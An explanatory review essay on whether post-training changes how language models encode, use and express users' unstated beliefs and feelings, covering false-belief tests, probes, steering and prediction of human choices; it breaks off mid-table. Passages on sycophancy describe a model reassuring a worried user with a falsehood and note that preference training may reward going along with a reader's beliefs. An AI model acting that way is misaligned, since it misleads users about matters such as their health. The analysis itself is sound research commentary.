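# Does post-training degrade how language models represent users' unstated states?

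## What the question means and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as short pieces called tokens and computes how probable each possible next token is. Developers turn such a network into a chat assistant in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human-written text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the later work that turns the base model into the assistant people talk to, and a model that has gone through some or all of it is a tuned model. People rarely tell an assistant everything relevant to their request, and they leave out what they fear, assume or hope to hear. It is an open question whether post-training weakens, preserves or improves a model's ability to infer these things.

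Post-training might weaken a model's representations of users' unstated states because it removes much of the reason to form them. What a person writes next often depends on what they feel or believe, so pretraining rewards inferences about writers. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a frustrated customer, who phrases things differently from a satisfied one. Post-training mostly stops rewarding these inferences, at least directly. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers mask the prompt, so the model learns only from the reply and not from predicting the user's words. But post-training could also reward these inferences indirectly, because a reply that misjudges the user is usually a worse reply, and training on good replies should therefore reward judging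 the user well.

### What each stage of post-training rewards

In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because it extends the pattern in its prompt. A tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

Three kinds of training produce this change, usually in this order. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rewards the model for giving high probability to the tokens of example replies. Preference training rewards whole replies that a human or automated judge would rate above the alternatives. In reasoning training, the model writes out its reasoning and is then rewarded for a final answer that a checker can confirm, typically in mathematics or code.

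Preference training is the stage that most obviously bears on users' feelings. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model that gives each reply a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of replies that people have compared. Both methods favor replies that judges like, which may include replies that pick up on a user's worry as well as replies that soothe it with a falsehood.

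Post-training recipes vary in practice. Tülu 3, whose developers documented it in full, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts for reasoning training. DeepSeek R1 went through a long run of reasoning training before its main round of SFT. In some newer recipes, developers train several specialist models and combine their skills at the end. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant shows only the combined effect of all the stages. To separate the effects of each stage, researchers need checkpoints, the saved copies of a model at successive points in its training, and few developers release them.

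### One message and three questions

An unstated state is a belief, emotion or intention that a user has but does not put into words. For example, a user might write, "This mole is nothing to worry about, right?" People who are sure do not usually ask, so the message suggests a fear that the mole is dangerous, a belief (possibly false) that it is harmless, and a wish for reassurance. Any of these guesses could be wrong, since the sender might be a medical student testing a chatbot.

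We can ask three separate questions about a model that receives this message. The first is whether its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text, contain information about the fear (encoding). The second is whether that information affects the reply (use). The third is whether the reply mentions the fear (expression).

A model can fail at encoding, use or expression separately. If its activations represent the user's fear and its reply calmly explains which changes in a mole call for a doctor, without mentioning feelings, it has encoded and used the state but not expressed it, and probably nobody minds. If the reply instead opens with "I can tell you're anxious" and then gives the same paragraph on skin cancer that the medical student would have received, the model has encoded and expressed the state but not used it in the advice. A model that fails at encoding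 cannot strictly use the information it lacks, but it can appear to. For example, a model that adds comforting words and a referral to every medical question will pass tests of use and expression here, even if its activations contain nothing about this particular user.

Sofroniew and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, gave their tuned model Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message similar to the mole message, in which a user has had chest pains for weeks and is sure that they mean nothing. The reply immediately addressed how serious the symptom was. Across eight messages of this sort, the team read emotions from the activations at the end of the user's text and at the start of the reply, and the two were barely correlated (0.11). So in this model, at least, the user's emotional state and the tone of the coming reply were separate. The experiment did not include a base model.

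Evidence that a model can encode information without using it predates that work. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to infer mental states and predict behaviour from them. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) split it into a "literal" kind, predicting what someone will do, and a "functional" kind, adapting to them. They had language models play a hundred rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always made the same move. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model predicted that move 96.8% of the time, and its chat-tuned version 92.1%. Yet both played little better than chance. The base model fell 0.97 points per round short of the best possible score and the tuned one 0.86, compared with about 1 for random play. Tuning made prediction slightly worse at all three model sizes. It seemed to make play slightly better, but the error margins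 for play overlap. The partner was a script with no beliefs or feelings, so the experiment shows a gap between prediction and use but doesn't test how models represent users.

The same distinction matters for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests. A model could give the sycophantic reply "Yes, it's nothing to worry about" to the mole message for either of two reasons. It may have missed the doubt in "right?" and taken the claim at face value, or its activations may have represented the user's wish for reassurance and the model acted on it. A model that represents users' states more accurately should be less sycophantic in the first case, but could be more sycophantic in the second. Separate experiments examine which parts of training push models towards such replies.

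### Four hypotheses and what they predict

Post-training could erase the model's information about a user's unstated state. It could also leave the information in place but stop it from affecting replies (disuse), or keep it in use but change what the model puts into words (changed expression). Alternatively, it could improve how the model represents, uses and expresses the information.

Researchers have three main kinds of tool for telling these apart. Behavioural tests examine only a model's outputs. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) uses probes to study the "user model", the information about the current user that a language model carries in its activations. It probes for age, gender, education and social status in Llama-2-Chat-13B, a tuned model. Steering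 means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and observing how its behaviour changes. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) computes such directions by subtracting the average activation for one class of user from the average for another, and covers 13 attributes in three models. The three models come from different families, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

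| Hypothesis | Behavioural test | Probe | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The tuned model does worse than its base model in every format | Accuracy falls to what the wording alone gives away | No direction for the state has a specific effect on replies |
| Disuse | Replies ignore the state, though a direct question may still get a correct answer | Accuracy holds up | The direction moves replies less than it does in the base model |
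| Changed expression | Replies fit the state but seldom name it, or deny it | Accuracy holds up | The direction still changes the advice and tone, but seldom makes the reply name the state |
| Improvement | The tuned model does better in every format | Accuracy rises further above what the wording gives away | The direction has an effect at least as strong, and more specific |

Most single results fit more than one row. Worse behaviour fits every row except improvement. A successful probe is evidence against erasure but only weak evidence about the other rows, because a model need not use the information that a probe can decode, as Garg (2026) stresses in *How High Is 0.6?*. A probe can also succeed by picking up on the wording alone. The mole message contains the word "worry", so a classifier that saw only the text could guess at fear. Garg rechecked four well-known probing claims against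 such a text-only baseline, including the claim that models represent users' demographics, and found that the wording largely explained some of the four.

Work on unexpressed emotion shows how hard it is to test for unstated states. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe on dialogues in which a character had an emotion but did not always show it. The probe identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases when the character was hiding the feeling and 39% when the conversation was on a neutral topic, compared with about 7% by chance. The researchers did not trust the probe, however, because it responded weakly on ordinary documents, and the passages it responded to had little emotional content. This suggested that it had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

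If a probe trained on the base model stops working on the tuned one, the information may only have moved. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their own tuned versions. The direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed nearly the same, and steering with the base model's version still worked after tuning. The direction behind refusals changed, and the base model's version had limited effect in the tuned model. Neither direction represents a user's state, but the results mean that a fair test of erasure requires training a new probe on each model.

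Wholesale erasure is the most extreme of the four hypotheses, and some facts about training are evidence against it. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network, and according to Lambert, OLMo 2's peak learning rate was thirty times smaller in SFT than in pretraining. RLHF also usually adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lambert describes lighter post-training as mostly drawing out abilities the base model already has, but does not expect this to stay true of the leading labs' recipes, which now use far more computation for reinforcement learning.

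### Why base and tuned models are hard to compare

Tuned models are trained with a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Base models have mostly learned from plain text. A researcher can give both models the same plain text, which may handicap the tuned one, or give each its preferred format, in which case both the model and the format differ. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for a false-belief test, a story in which a character misses a change and the model must say where the character will look. In one story, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The 21 tuned models averaged 59.4% when they completed the plain sentence "David thinks the wine is in the", and 62% when the same item came as a question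 in their own chat format. The gap is under three points, but a researcher who ignored format could mistake a difference of that size for an effect of post-training.

The scoring method can matter more than formatting. When Lambert asked the base model Llama 3.1 405B to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it produced the right name and then continued with text about executive orders and plant-breeding treaties. Strict scoring of the generated text could mark that wrong. The common alternative is to skip generation and check which candidate answer the model assigns the highest probability. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of scoring on 95 models and about 89,000 multiple-choice questions, nearly all about facts and reasoning. When each candidate answer was turned into a full statement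 and the statements were ranked by probability, tuning made little difference. When the models were prompted for an answer instead, accuracy rose steeply with model size, and prompting began to outperform statement ranking at smaller sizes in tuned models than in base models. Two researchers using the same models and questions could therefore reach different conclusions, one that post-training improves a model and the other that it changes almost nothing. Results can also differ between token-probability methods, since scoring the answer options alongside the question produced results that behaved like those from prompting.

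Refusals introduce another bias. A tuned model asked what the sender of the mole message believes may reply that it cannot diagnose skin conditions. Counting this reply as a wrong answer makes it look as if post-training erased the model's representation of the sender's belief. Excluding refusals leaves only the questions the tuned model answered, which may well be the easier ones.

Tuned models also vary their answers less. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) asked models to draw at random from simple distributions, such as a 70/30 split between two options, and measured the distance between the draws and the target on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The mean distance rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the tuned one for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B.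 In OLMo-2, which has public checkpoints, it rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reasoning training.

This matters because people who send the same message are in different states. If 70 of every 100 people who send the mole message are frightened and 30 are just curious, a tuned model might guess "frightened" every time and still give the right proportions when asked for them. Jang and colleagues saw this pattern on 100 opinion-survey questions. When GPT-4o, a tuned model, answered as one invented respondent after another, its answers missed the real distribution by 0.46, compared with 0.22 when it was asked for the distribution directly. The model therefore had at least some information about the distribution that its repeated answers did not show.

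### Whose state the test measures

Very few experiments measure the unstated state of a real person who is talking to the model. Many use story characters, whose states have a correct answer that can be worked out from the text. Others use participants in surveys or experiments, and a model succeeds by matching the choices made across a population. For the current user, there is often no known correct answer, and studies that need one tend to use invented users. The conversations behind *Designing a Dashboard*, for instance, were synthetic.

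Post-training may also affect these targets differently. It gives the user, whose words the model no longer learns to predict, a special place in the conversation that David does not have. Post-training does seem to make models worse at imitating users. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reviews evidence that base models stay closer to human behaviour than tuned ones. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), models trained to write the user's side of a chat did not benefit from starting as a stronger assistant. The one that started as an 8-billion-parameter assistant predicted users' words less well than the one that started with 1 billion. But writing like a user is a different skill from recognizing what a user feels, and a model could lose much of its ability to imitate users and still interpret the mole message correctly.

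Results on characters are more likely to carry over to users if a model handles the two in the same way. Sofroniew and colleagues found some evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. The model had one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and a nearly unrelated set for the other party's, and both sets stayed much the same when the team replaced the user and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". Directions the team derived from stories resembled the speaker's set. This evidence covers only emotions, not beliefs, and comes from one tuned model.

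## False-belief tests before and after post-training

False-belief tests allow some of the cleanest comparisons between a base model and its tuned versions, because the story determines the right answer and all the models can complete the same sentence. But the tests measure beliefs held by the story's characters rather than by users, and these are nearly always beliefs about where an object is.

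### Early comparisons

*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3, then one of the largest base models, on machine-generated stories in which people enter and leave rooms and move objects. Given a few solved examples, the largest version correctly answered 90–100% of the questions about where an object was or had been. It correctly answered at most 60% of the questions about where a character would look for the object, and guessing would give 50%.

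In March 2023 the team added OpenAI's tuned models, this time without solved examples. Two of them beat the GPT-3 base model by 17 and 19 percentage points, but the improvement came from the factual questions. GPT-4 still answered only 59% of the mental-state questions correctly. On this evidence, post-training helped models follow the events of a story but barely improved their ability to track the characters' beliefs.

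Questions about characters' motives and feelings gave a different result. When the team ranked three candidate answers by the probability each model assigned them, the base model got 45% right, a model with SFT 53% and a model with RLHF 55%. When the models had to name the letter of the right answer, only those with RLHF scored above chance, and GPT-4 reached 79%. The apparent benefit of post-training depended heavily on the scoring method, as Bondielli and colleagues later found for factual questions. GPT-4 may also have seen some of these questions in training.

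In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) compared four base models and seven tuned ones with 73 children aged 7 to 10. Averaged over all the tests, several of the larger tuned models reached the children's level, but no base model did. On the simplest false-belief question, however, three of the four base models outscored the children. The comparison was uneven because the base models completed sentences while the tuned models answered questions, and most of the base models had no tuned counterpart. In the one clear pair, built on Falcon-7B, the tuned version failed every second-order question (about what one character thinks another believes), while the base model did not fail them all.

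Van Duijn and colleagues suggested that post-training rewards cooperative communication, much as other people reward it in a growing child, and that cooperating well requires taking the other person's perspective. If so, post-training should improve theory of mind. Testing this requires comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model on the same stories, with the same wording and scoring.

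### The 192-item test and its scoring

Several later studies use a set of stories by Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, who wrote 12 new scenarios so that GPT-3 could not have met them in training. David and Marta's wine is one of them. Each scenario has 16 versions, which come from four two-way choices:

- David is either out when Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge (false belief), or he watches her do it (true belief).
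- The last sentence either mentions his belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") or implies it through an action ("David goes to get the wine from the"). Researchers call these the explicit and implicit versions.
- The story mentions either the garage or the fridge first.
- It mentions either the garage or the fridge most recently.

Every version names both places twice, so a model that always repeats the last place mentioned will get half of the 192 items right, which is no better than guessing.

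The score compares the probabilities the model gives to the two places. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) defines it as log₂(*p*(start)/*p*(end)), where "start" is the place David left the wine and "end" is the place Marta put it. If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10, the ratio is 3 and the score is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. The other 0.60, spread over all other words, doesn't affect the score. A positive score means the model gives the garage a higher probability than the fridge as the place David will look, which is correct if he missed the move and wrong if he watched it.

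Accuracy is the share of items on which the score has the right sign, so it ignores how strongly a model favors its answer. Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.29 count the same as 0.30 and 0.01. Accuracy can also hide a bias. A model that favors the garage whatever David saw will get every false-belief item right, every true-belief item wrong, and 50% overall. If tuning makes a model more likely to say "garage", its false-belief accuracy will rise even if it is no better at tracking what David knows. A gain on false-belief items is good evidence of better tracking only if the model doesn't lose a similar amount on true-belief items.

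People also make mistakes on the test. Among the 613 participants whom Trott and colleagues kept after attention checks, accuracy was 82.7%. Without any exclusions, it was 55.8%. A tuned version of GPT-3 scored 74.5%. When the researchers used each model's most probable next word instead of comparing the probabilities of two places, this tuned model scored 73.4% and the original base model 60.4%. Tuning may explain this 13-point difference, but OpenAI disclosed too little about the two models to rule out other differences between them.

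### Seventeen open models

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested van Duijn's earlier hypothesis more fairly by giving the 192 items to 17 models with public weights. The models were base, instruct (tuned to follow instructions) or reasoning variants, and all completed the same sentences. They then fitted a logistic regression, in which each coefficient is a change in the log-odds of a correct answer.

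Instruct and reasoning models both did better overall than base models, with coefficients of 0.33 for instruct models and 0.74 for reasoning models. If a model was right half the time, a change of 0.33 would raise its accuracy to 58%, and a change of 0.74 would raise it to 68%. The estimate for reasoning models is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 1.39.

These averages hide opposite effects in base models. The word "thinks" raised accuracy when the character had missed the move and lowered it when the character had watched. The action sentence did the reverse. "David thinks the wine is in the" pushed models towards the garage, and "David goes to get the wine from the" pushed them towards the fridge, to some extent regardless of what David had seen.

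Instruction tuning reduced the failure on implicit false beliefs (a coefficient of 0.37), as the cooperation hypothesis predicts. Reasoning training made that failure worse (−1.09) and also lowered accuracy on true beliefs (−0.93). These coefficients are adjustments within a regression with many interacting terms, so they indicate direction and rough size but don't translate directly into accuracies. They are also cumulative, so the figures for reasoning models include the effects of any SFT and preference training those models went through.

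The result for reasoning models deserves less weight than the others. Only two of the six families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, included reasoning variants. The researchers also scored only the next word, so the models could not write out the reasoning that their training had rewarded. This is a fair test of how reasoning training affects a model's immediate expectations, but it poorly measures how well the model understands David when it can reason before answering.

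Studies disagree about how well reasoning models handle theory-of-mind tasks. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better than non-reasoning counterparts such as DeepSeek-V3, and limiting the length of their reasoning improved their results. One problem was that they matched the answer options to the story instead of working through it step by step. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which used established psychological tests and newly designed prompts, reaches the more favorable conclusion stated in its title.

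In a 2026 study of 41 open models, Trott and colleagues used the same 192 items to test whether a model's size, the amount of text it was trained on or instruction tuning predicted its accuracy. Only size did, and a tenfold increase in parameters went with about 8 more points of accuracy. OLMo 2 13B scored highest, at 74.5%, and its base and tuned versions both reached roughly that level.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Trott and colleagues reduced each model's results to a single average, so a loss elsewhere would offset a gain on implicit false beliefs. Their regression also pooled the models instead of comparing each base model with its own tuned version, so differences between model families could easily hide a modest effect. Most likely, ordinary instruction tuning has a small positive effect on this test, and model size matters a good deal more.

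### OLMo 2, stage by stage

OLMo 2 is the most informative family here because both its checkpoints and its training data are public. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched that data for the 192 items and found none. The table shows their results for the four base model sizes at the end of the main pretraining phase.

| Item | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character missed the move, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
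| Character missed the move, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Character watched the move, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Character watched the move, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

The 7B model almost always predicts that the character will go to the object's real location, whether or not the character knows about it. The 13B model averages 64%, with near-perfect accuracy on explicit false beliefs and accuracy far below chance on explicit true beliefs. When the story says David watched Marta put the wine in the fridge and then continues "David thinks the wine is in the", the 13B model usually rates "garage" as more likely than "fridge". Both are base models, so post-training didn't cause these errors.

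Post-training with SFT and DPO somewhat improved the smaller models' performance on false-belief items. The 32B model had little room to improve and gained least. On true-belief items, tuning mostly made no difference, but the 1B model got worse on the implicit items and the 32B model got markedly worse overall. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the largest model had learned the general pattern of false-belief stories and applied it even when the character knew the truth. If so, tuning strengthened this tendency, which would be a real loss for anyone relying on the model to recognize when a person is well informed.

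Rivière and colleagues followed three of the same OLMo 2 sizes (1B, 7B and 13B) through pretraining and each stage of post-training. In the 13B model, accuracy on the "thinks" items stayed stable throughout post-training, so the failure on explicit true beliefs persisted. Accuracy on implicit false beliefs improved markedly, with SFT and DPO contributing most. This is arguably the most favourable result for post-training in the false-belief literature, because these items give no verbal hint that the belief might be wrong and the model has to work that out from what the character saw. A general drift towards answering with the starting place doesn't explain the gain, since tuning had little effect on the 13B model's true-belief accuracy in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results.

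Rivière and colleagues also tested Pythia, an older family of base models trained on less than a tenth as much text as OLMo 2. Pythia models scored around chance at every size, even at 12 billion parameters. Doing well on this test seems to require both a large enough model and a great deal of training text, and models acquire most of this ability before post-training starts.

The two teams agree that the response to "thinks" arises in pretraining, and that SFT and DPO help with false beliefs but not true ones. However, both teams used the same 12 scenarios, and their evidence on separate training stages comes largely from the same OLMo 2 checkpoints. Their agreement therefore shows that the finding holds despite small differences in scoring, but not that it would hold for other stories or other developers' training recipes.

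### What the word "thinks" does

Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran a steering experiment on the tuned 7B version of OLMo 2 to test whether the verb itself drives the answers. They took pairs of items that differed only in the last sentence, which used either "thinks" or "goes to get", and recorded the model's activations at the final token of each. They call the average difference between the two a "think" vector. For each scenario they tested, they computed the vector from the other 11, so it could carry no information about that story. They then added the vector to the activations or subtracted it while the model read the item.

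Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12, and most results were consistent with the verb pushing answers towards the starting place. Adding the vector to "goes to get" items raised accuracy when the character had missed the move and lowered it when the character had watched. Subtracting it did the opposite. On "thinks" items, subtracting the vector lowered accuracy for false beliefs and raised it for true ones. The exception was that adding the vector to explicit false-belief items, where accuracy was already near its ceiling, slightly lowered accuracy when no change was expected. The researchers suspect that the redundant signal disrupted the model.

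Moving activations along a single direction can make this model look better or worse at theory of mind, even though that direction carries no information about what David saw. Researchers who find that tuning improved a false-belief score should therefore check whether it only moved activations along this direction. This experiment can't show whether that happened in OLMo 2, because it did not include the base model.

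Rivière and colleagues also changed whose belief the last sentence was about. Marta moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is. Yet when the sentence began "Marta thinks", the 13B model tended to predict the wrong place. This tendency was stronger when David held a false belief, though his belief should have no bearing on Marta's. The model could usually say where the object was at the end of the story and who had moved it, but when asked who had put it in its original place, it kept naming the mover. This is strange because the model predicts David's search so well, and David's belief depends on his having put the wine there. These errors come from a pretraining checkpoint, so post-training did not cause them.

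Trott and colleagues found that people, like the models, chose the starting place more often after "thinks", and the size of the human effect fell almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. Someone who knows that the wine is in the fridge, and that David saw it go there, would normally say that David *knows* it is in the fridge, so choosing "thinks" hints that he may be mistaken. A model that has picked up this hint has learned something true about how people talk about minds. However, what the character had seen affected human answers more than it affected the answers of any of the 41 models.

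### Does a better score mean better belief tracking?

A version of this worry dates from the first claims that language models had theory of mind. In a classic test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about what is inside. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, GPT-3.5, a tuned model, often passed the original test and failed the altered one. Like the 13B model when David has watched the move, it attributed a false belief to someone who could see the truth.

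Trott and colleagues describe three ways to interpret a language model passing a false-belief test. Someone who judges minds by behaviour will credit the model with some ability to reason about beliefs. Someone who thinks a text predictor cannot have this ability in principle will conclude that the test is flawed. A third view is that the test is valid for people but not for language models, because the two may solve it in different ways. This view complicates comparing one model before and after tuning, because tuning might also change how the model solves the test. The two scores would then not measure quite the same thing.

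Evidence from inside a model suggests that it does something between tracking beliefs and relying on surface wording. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model, and swapped the output of one head at a time between pairs of matched stories. Heads around layers 29 to 35 registered whether a character's belief differed from reality, and heads in later layers then retrieved the answer.

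The heads that detected a mismatch also did so for things without minds. They responded in much the same way to a photograph taken before an object moved and to a copy of a Python list made before the original changed. A steering direction computed from the photograph stories shifted answers to the belief stories slightly more than one computed from the belief stories did.

On this account, the model infers that David's information is out of date rather than just responding to the word "thinks". But it does so with a mechanism that handles out-of-date information in general, and the result doesn't require the model to represent David as having a mind. Sahin and colleagues allow that the model may also have processes specific to beliefs. They did not test a base model, so their work can't show whether post-training created this mechanism, strengthened it or left it unchanged.

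Another difficulty is that a base model may have an ability it doesn't show. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used very short items. In one, Anna believes the cup is blue but it is red, and the model must complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Without examples, base models failed on the sentence about reality because they tended to repeat the color mentioned last. With a few solved examples in the prompt, they completed both sentences correctly, even though the examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test items.

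Tuning could raise a score the way the examples did, by prompting the model to use an ability it already has. A low score for a base model is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, which is one reason researchers also use probes to look for beliefs in the activations.

### From David to a live user

These results are evidence against the simplest form of the erasure hypothesis, at least for characters. In OLMo 2, tuned models did somewhat better than their base models on false beliefs and about the same on most true ones. The main exceptions were the 32B model's loss on true beliefs and the uneven results of reasoning models, which seem to come more from a stronger habit of answering than from lost information. All these results come from open models with at most about 70 billion parameters, and the leading assistants of late 2026 have had much heavier post-training.

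The implicit items are the closest match to a user's unstated state because the character's belief appears only through an action. A user who writes "I've cancelled my appointment about the mole" likewise reveals a belief without stating it. SFT and DPO helped most on these items in the 13B model, which is mildly encouraging. It would be concerning if reasoning training does weaken a model's immediate grasp of them, though a model that reasons before it replies might recover what it had missed.

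The false-belief story differs from the conversation about the mole in several ways. The story includes everything relevant that David saw, whereas the user who cancelled the appointment hasn't said what they read or what a relative told them, so the model has to infer it. The story also gives the wine's real location, while nobody in the conversation knows whether the mole is dangerous. The 192 items test beliefs about locations, not fear, hope or the wish for reassurance. The closest evidence on feelings is Sap and colleagues' comparison of OpenAI models, which found some improvement with tuning but also tested only characters in stories.

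The largest difference between David and a user is probably that David never reads the answer. Preference training rewards replies that a reader likes, so it may teach a model to treat the reader's beliefs differently from a character's, for instance by going along with them. A false-belief test can't detect this, because training doesn't reward a model for agreeing with David. These studies also don't show whether models respond to "I think" as they do to "thinks". If they do, a user who writes "I think the mole is harmless" would give the model a slight cue that the belief is wrong, but a user who cancels the appointment without stating the belief would not.

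## Predicting what people will do

Researchers have used large archives of human choices in experiments to compare how well base models and their tuned versions predict what people will do. Most of this evidence favors the base models. Predicting these choices takes some grasp of what people tend to want and believe. A false-belief story has one right answer that a careful reader can work out, but people in real experiments gamble, bargain and bear grudges, and two people in the same position often do different things. None of the participants was talking to the model under test.

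### Scoring a prediction by its likelihood

Suppose 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose B. One model gives A a probability of 0.60 and another gives it 0.95. If each model had to predict a single option, both would predict A and be right 60% of the time.

Negative log-likelihood, the usual score in this work, distinguishes the two models. The score for one choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person actually did, and researchers average it over all the choices. Lower is better. The first model scores −(0.6 ln 0.60 + 0.4 ln 0.40) = 0.67. The second scores −(0.6 ln 0.95 + 0.4 ln 0.05) = 1.23, mostly because each person who picks B adds about 3 to the total before averaging. A model that gave each option a probability of 50% would score 0.69. Even a model that had the preference backwards, at 40/60, would score 0.75, which is better than the second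 model's score.

Jang and colleagues found that tuned models vary their answers less than base models do. A worse likelihood score could therefore mean that a tuned model no longer predicts which option people prefer, or only that it predicts more agreement among them than there is. Accuracy helps to distinguish these cases, because overestimating agreement alone doesn't change which option a model ranks first.

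### A small loss across hundreds of experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201 for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, the largest comparison so far. Psych-201 contains transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what they saw and everything they answered. In one experiment, people press a key to say whether a compound such as "bunkpunk" or "bloodshed" is an English word. One participant answered that "seaplane" isn't. To predict people well, a model has to assign some probability to answers like that, and by the fiftieth word it can use that person's previous 49 answers.

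The team tested the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families, and the base model beat its tuned version in almost every comparison. They report the loss as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. The loss averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with extra training on images. These effects are small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the reasoning model was worse than a random score from its base model about 54% of the time. But some responses are hard for any model to predict, which widens the spread, so *d* can be small even if the tuned model is consistently worse.

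In the Qwen family, the gap between base and instruction-tuned models has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved too, so the newer tuned models may still predict people as well as the older ones did. The trend comes from a single developer's models, and we can't tell from it which change to the training recipe was responsible.

Prompt format doesn't explain the loss. Tuned models did even worse when the researchers put the transcripts into the models' chat templates than they did with the plain text used in the main comparison.

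Overconfidence can't explain all of the decline either. If tuning only turned 60/40 predictions into 95/5 ones, accuracy would stay the same, but the tuned models were also less accurate on the experiments with a fixed set of options. Overconfidence could still account for much of the loss in likelihood, and comparing accuracy doesn't measure how much. One way to find out would be to soften each tuned model's probabilities until they fit the human data as well as possible, then score it again.

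Further training can also improve a model's predictions of what people will do. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices from Psych-101 (the smaller predecessor of Psych-201), predicted people better on tasks outside its training set. The average *d* was 0.28 (standard error 0.10), twice the size of the loss from reasoning training. So the loss seems to depend on what post-training rewards.

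### Facts about a person and records of what they did

Binz and colleagues also tried adding a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any diagnosis or questionnaire scores. This changed the predictions by a *d* of between −0.02 and 0.02 for both base and tuned models. It didn't help even in developmental studies, where age is known to matter.

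Perhaps the models couldn't use these facts, or perhaps the facts added little to a transcript that already contained the person's earlier answers. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the second explanation in *Cross-Centaur*. They recruited about 600 people, assigned each six decision tasks, and trained Qwen3-8B to predict a person's choices in one task from a record of their choices in another. Then they replaced the record with a stranger's or removed it. In tasks about risk and delayed rewards, the model scored 0.79 with the right person's record, 0.86 with a stranger's and 0.89 with none (again, lower is better). In tasks about sharing and cooperation, the scores were 1.07, 1.12 and 1.13.

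So what someone did in one setting helps predict what they will do in another, and a language model can learn to use this information. Without this training, the records improved the predictions of Qwen3-8B, which is already post-trained, on risk and learning from rewards, but worsened them on social choices. Asano and colleagues didn't test the corresponding base model, so it's unclear whether post-training is the reason.

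### Bargaining with someone who remembers

The most lopsided result comes from a study of five games. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that may shrink with each round of delay. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product to a buyer, who learns over 20 rounds how far to trust the seller. The third game is a price negotiation. The other two are repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other, and the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. All the human participants played against language models, and most didn't know it.

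For each decision, the researchers recorded the probability a model gave to a choice such as accepting an offer. They then correlated these probabilities with what people did. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. The table lists wins for base models first and wins for tuned models second.

| Game | All rounds | First round only | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
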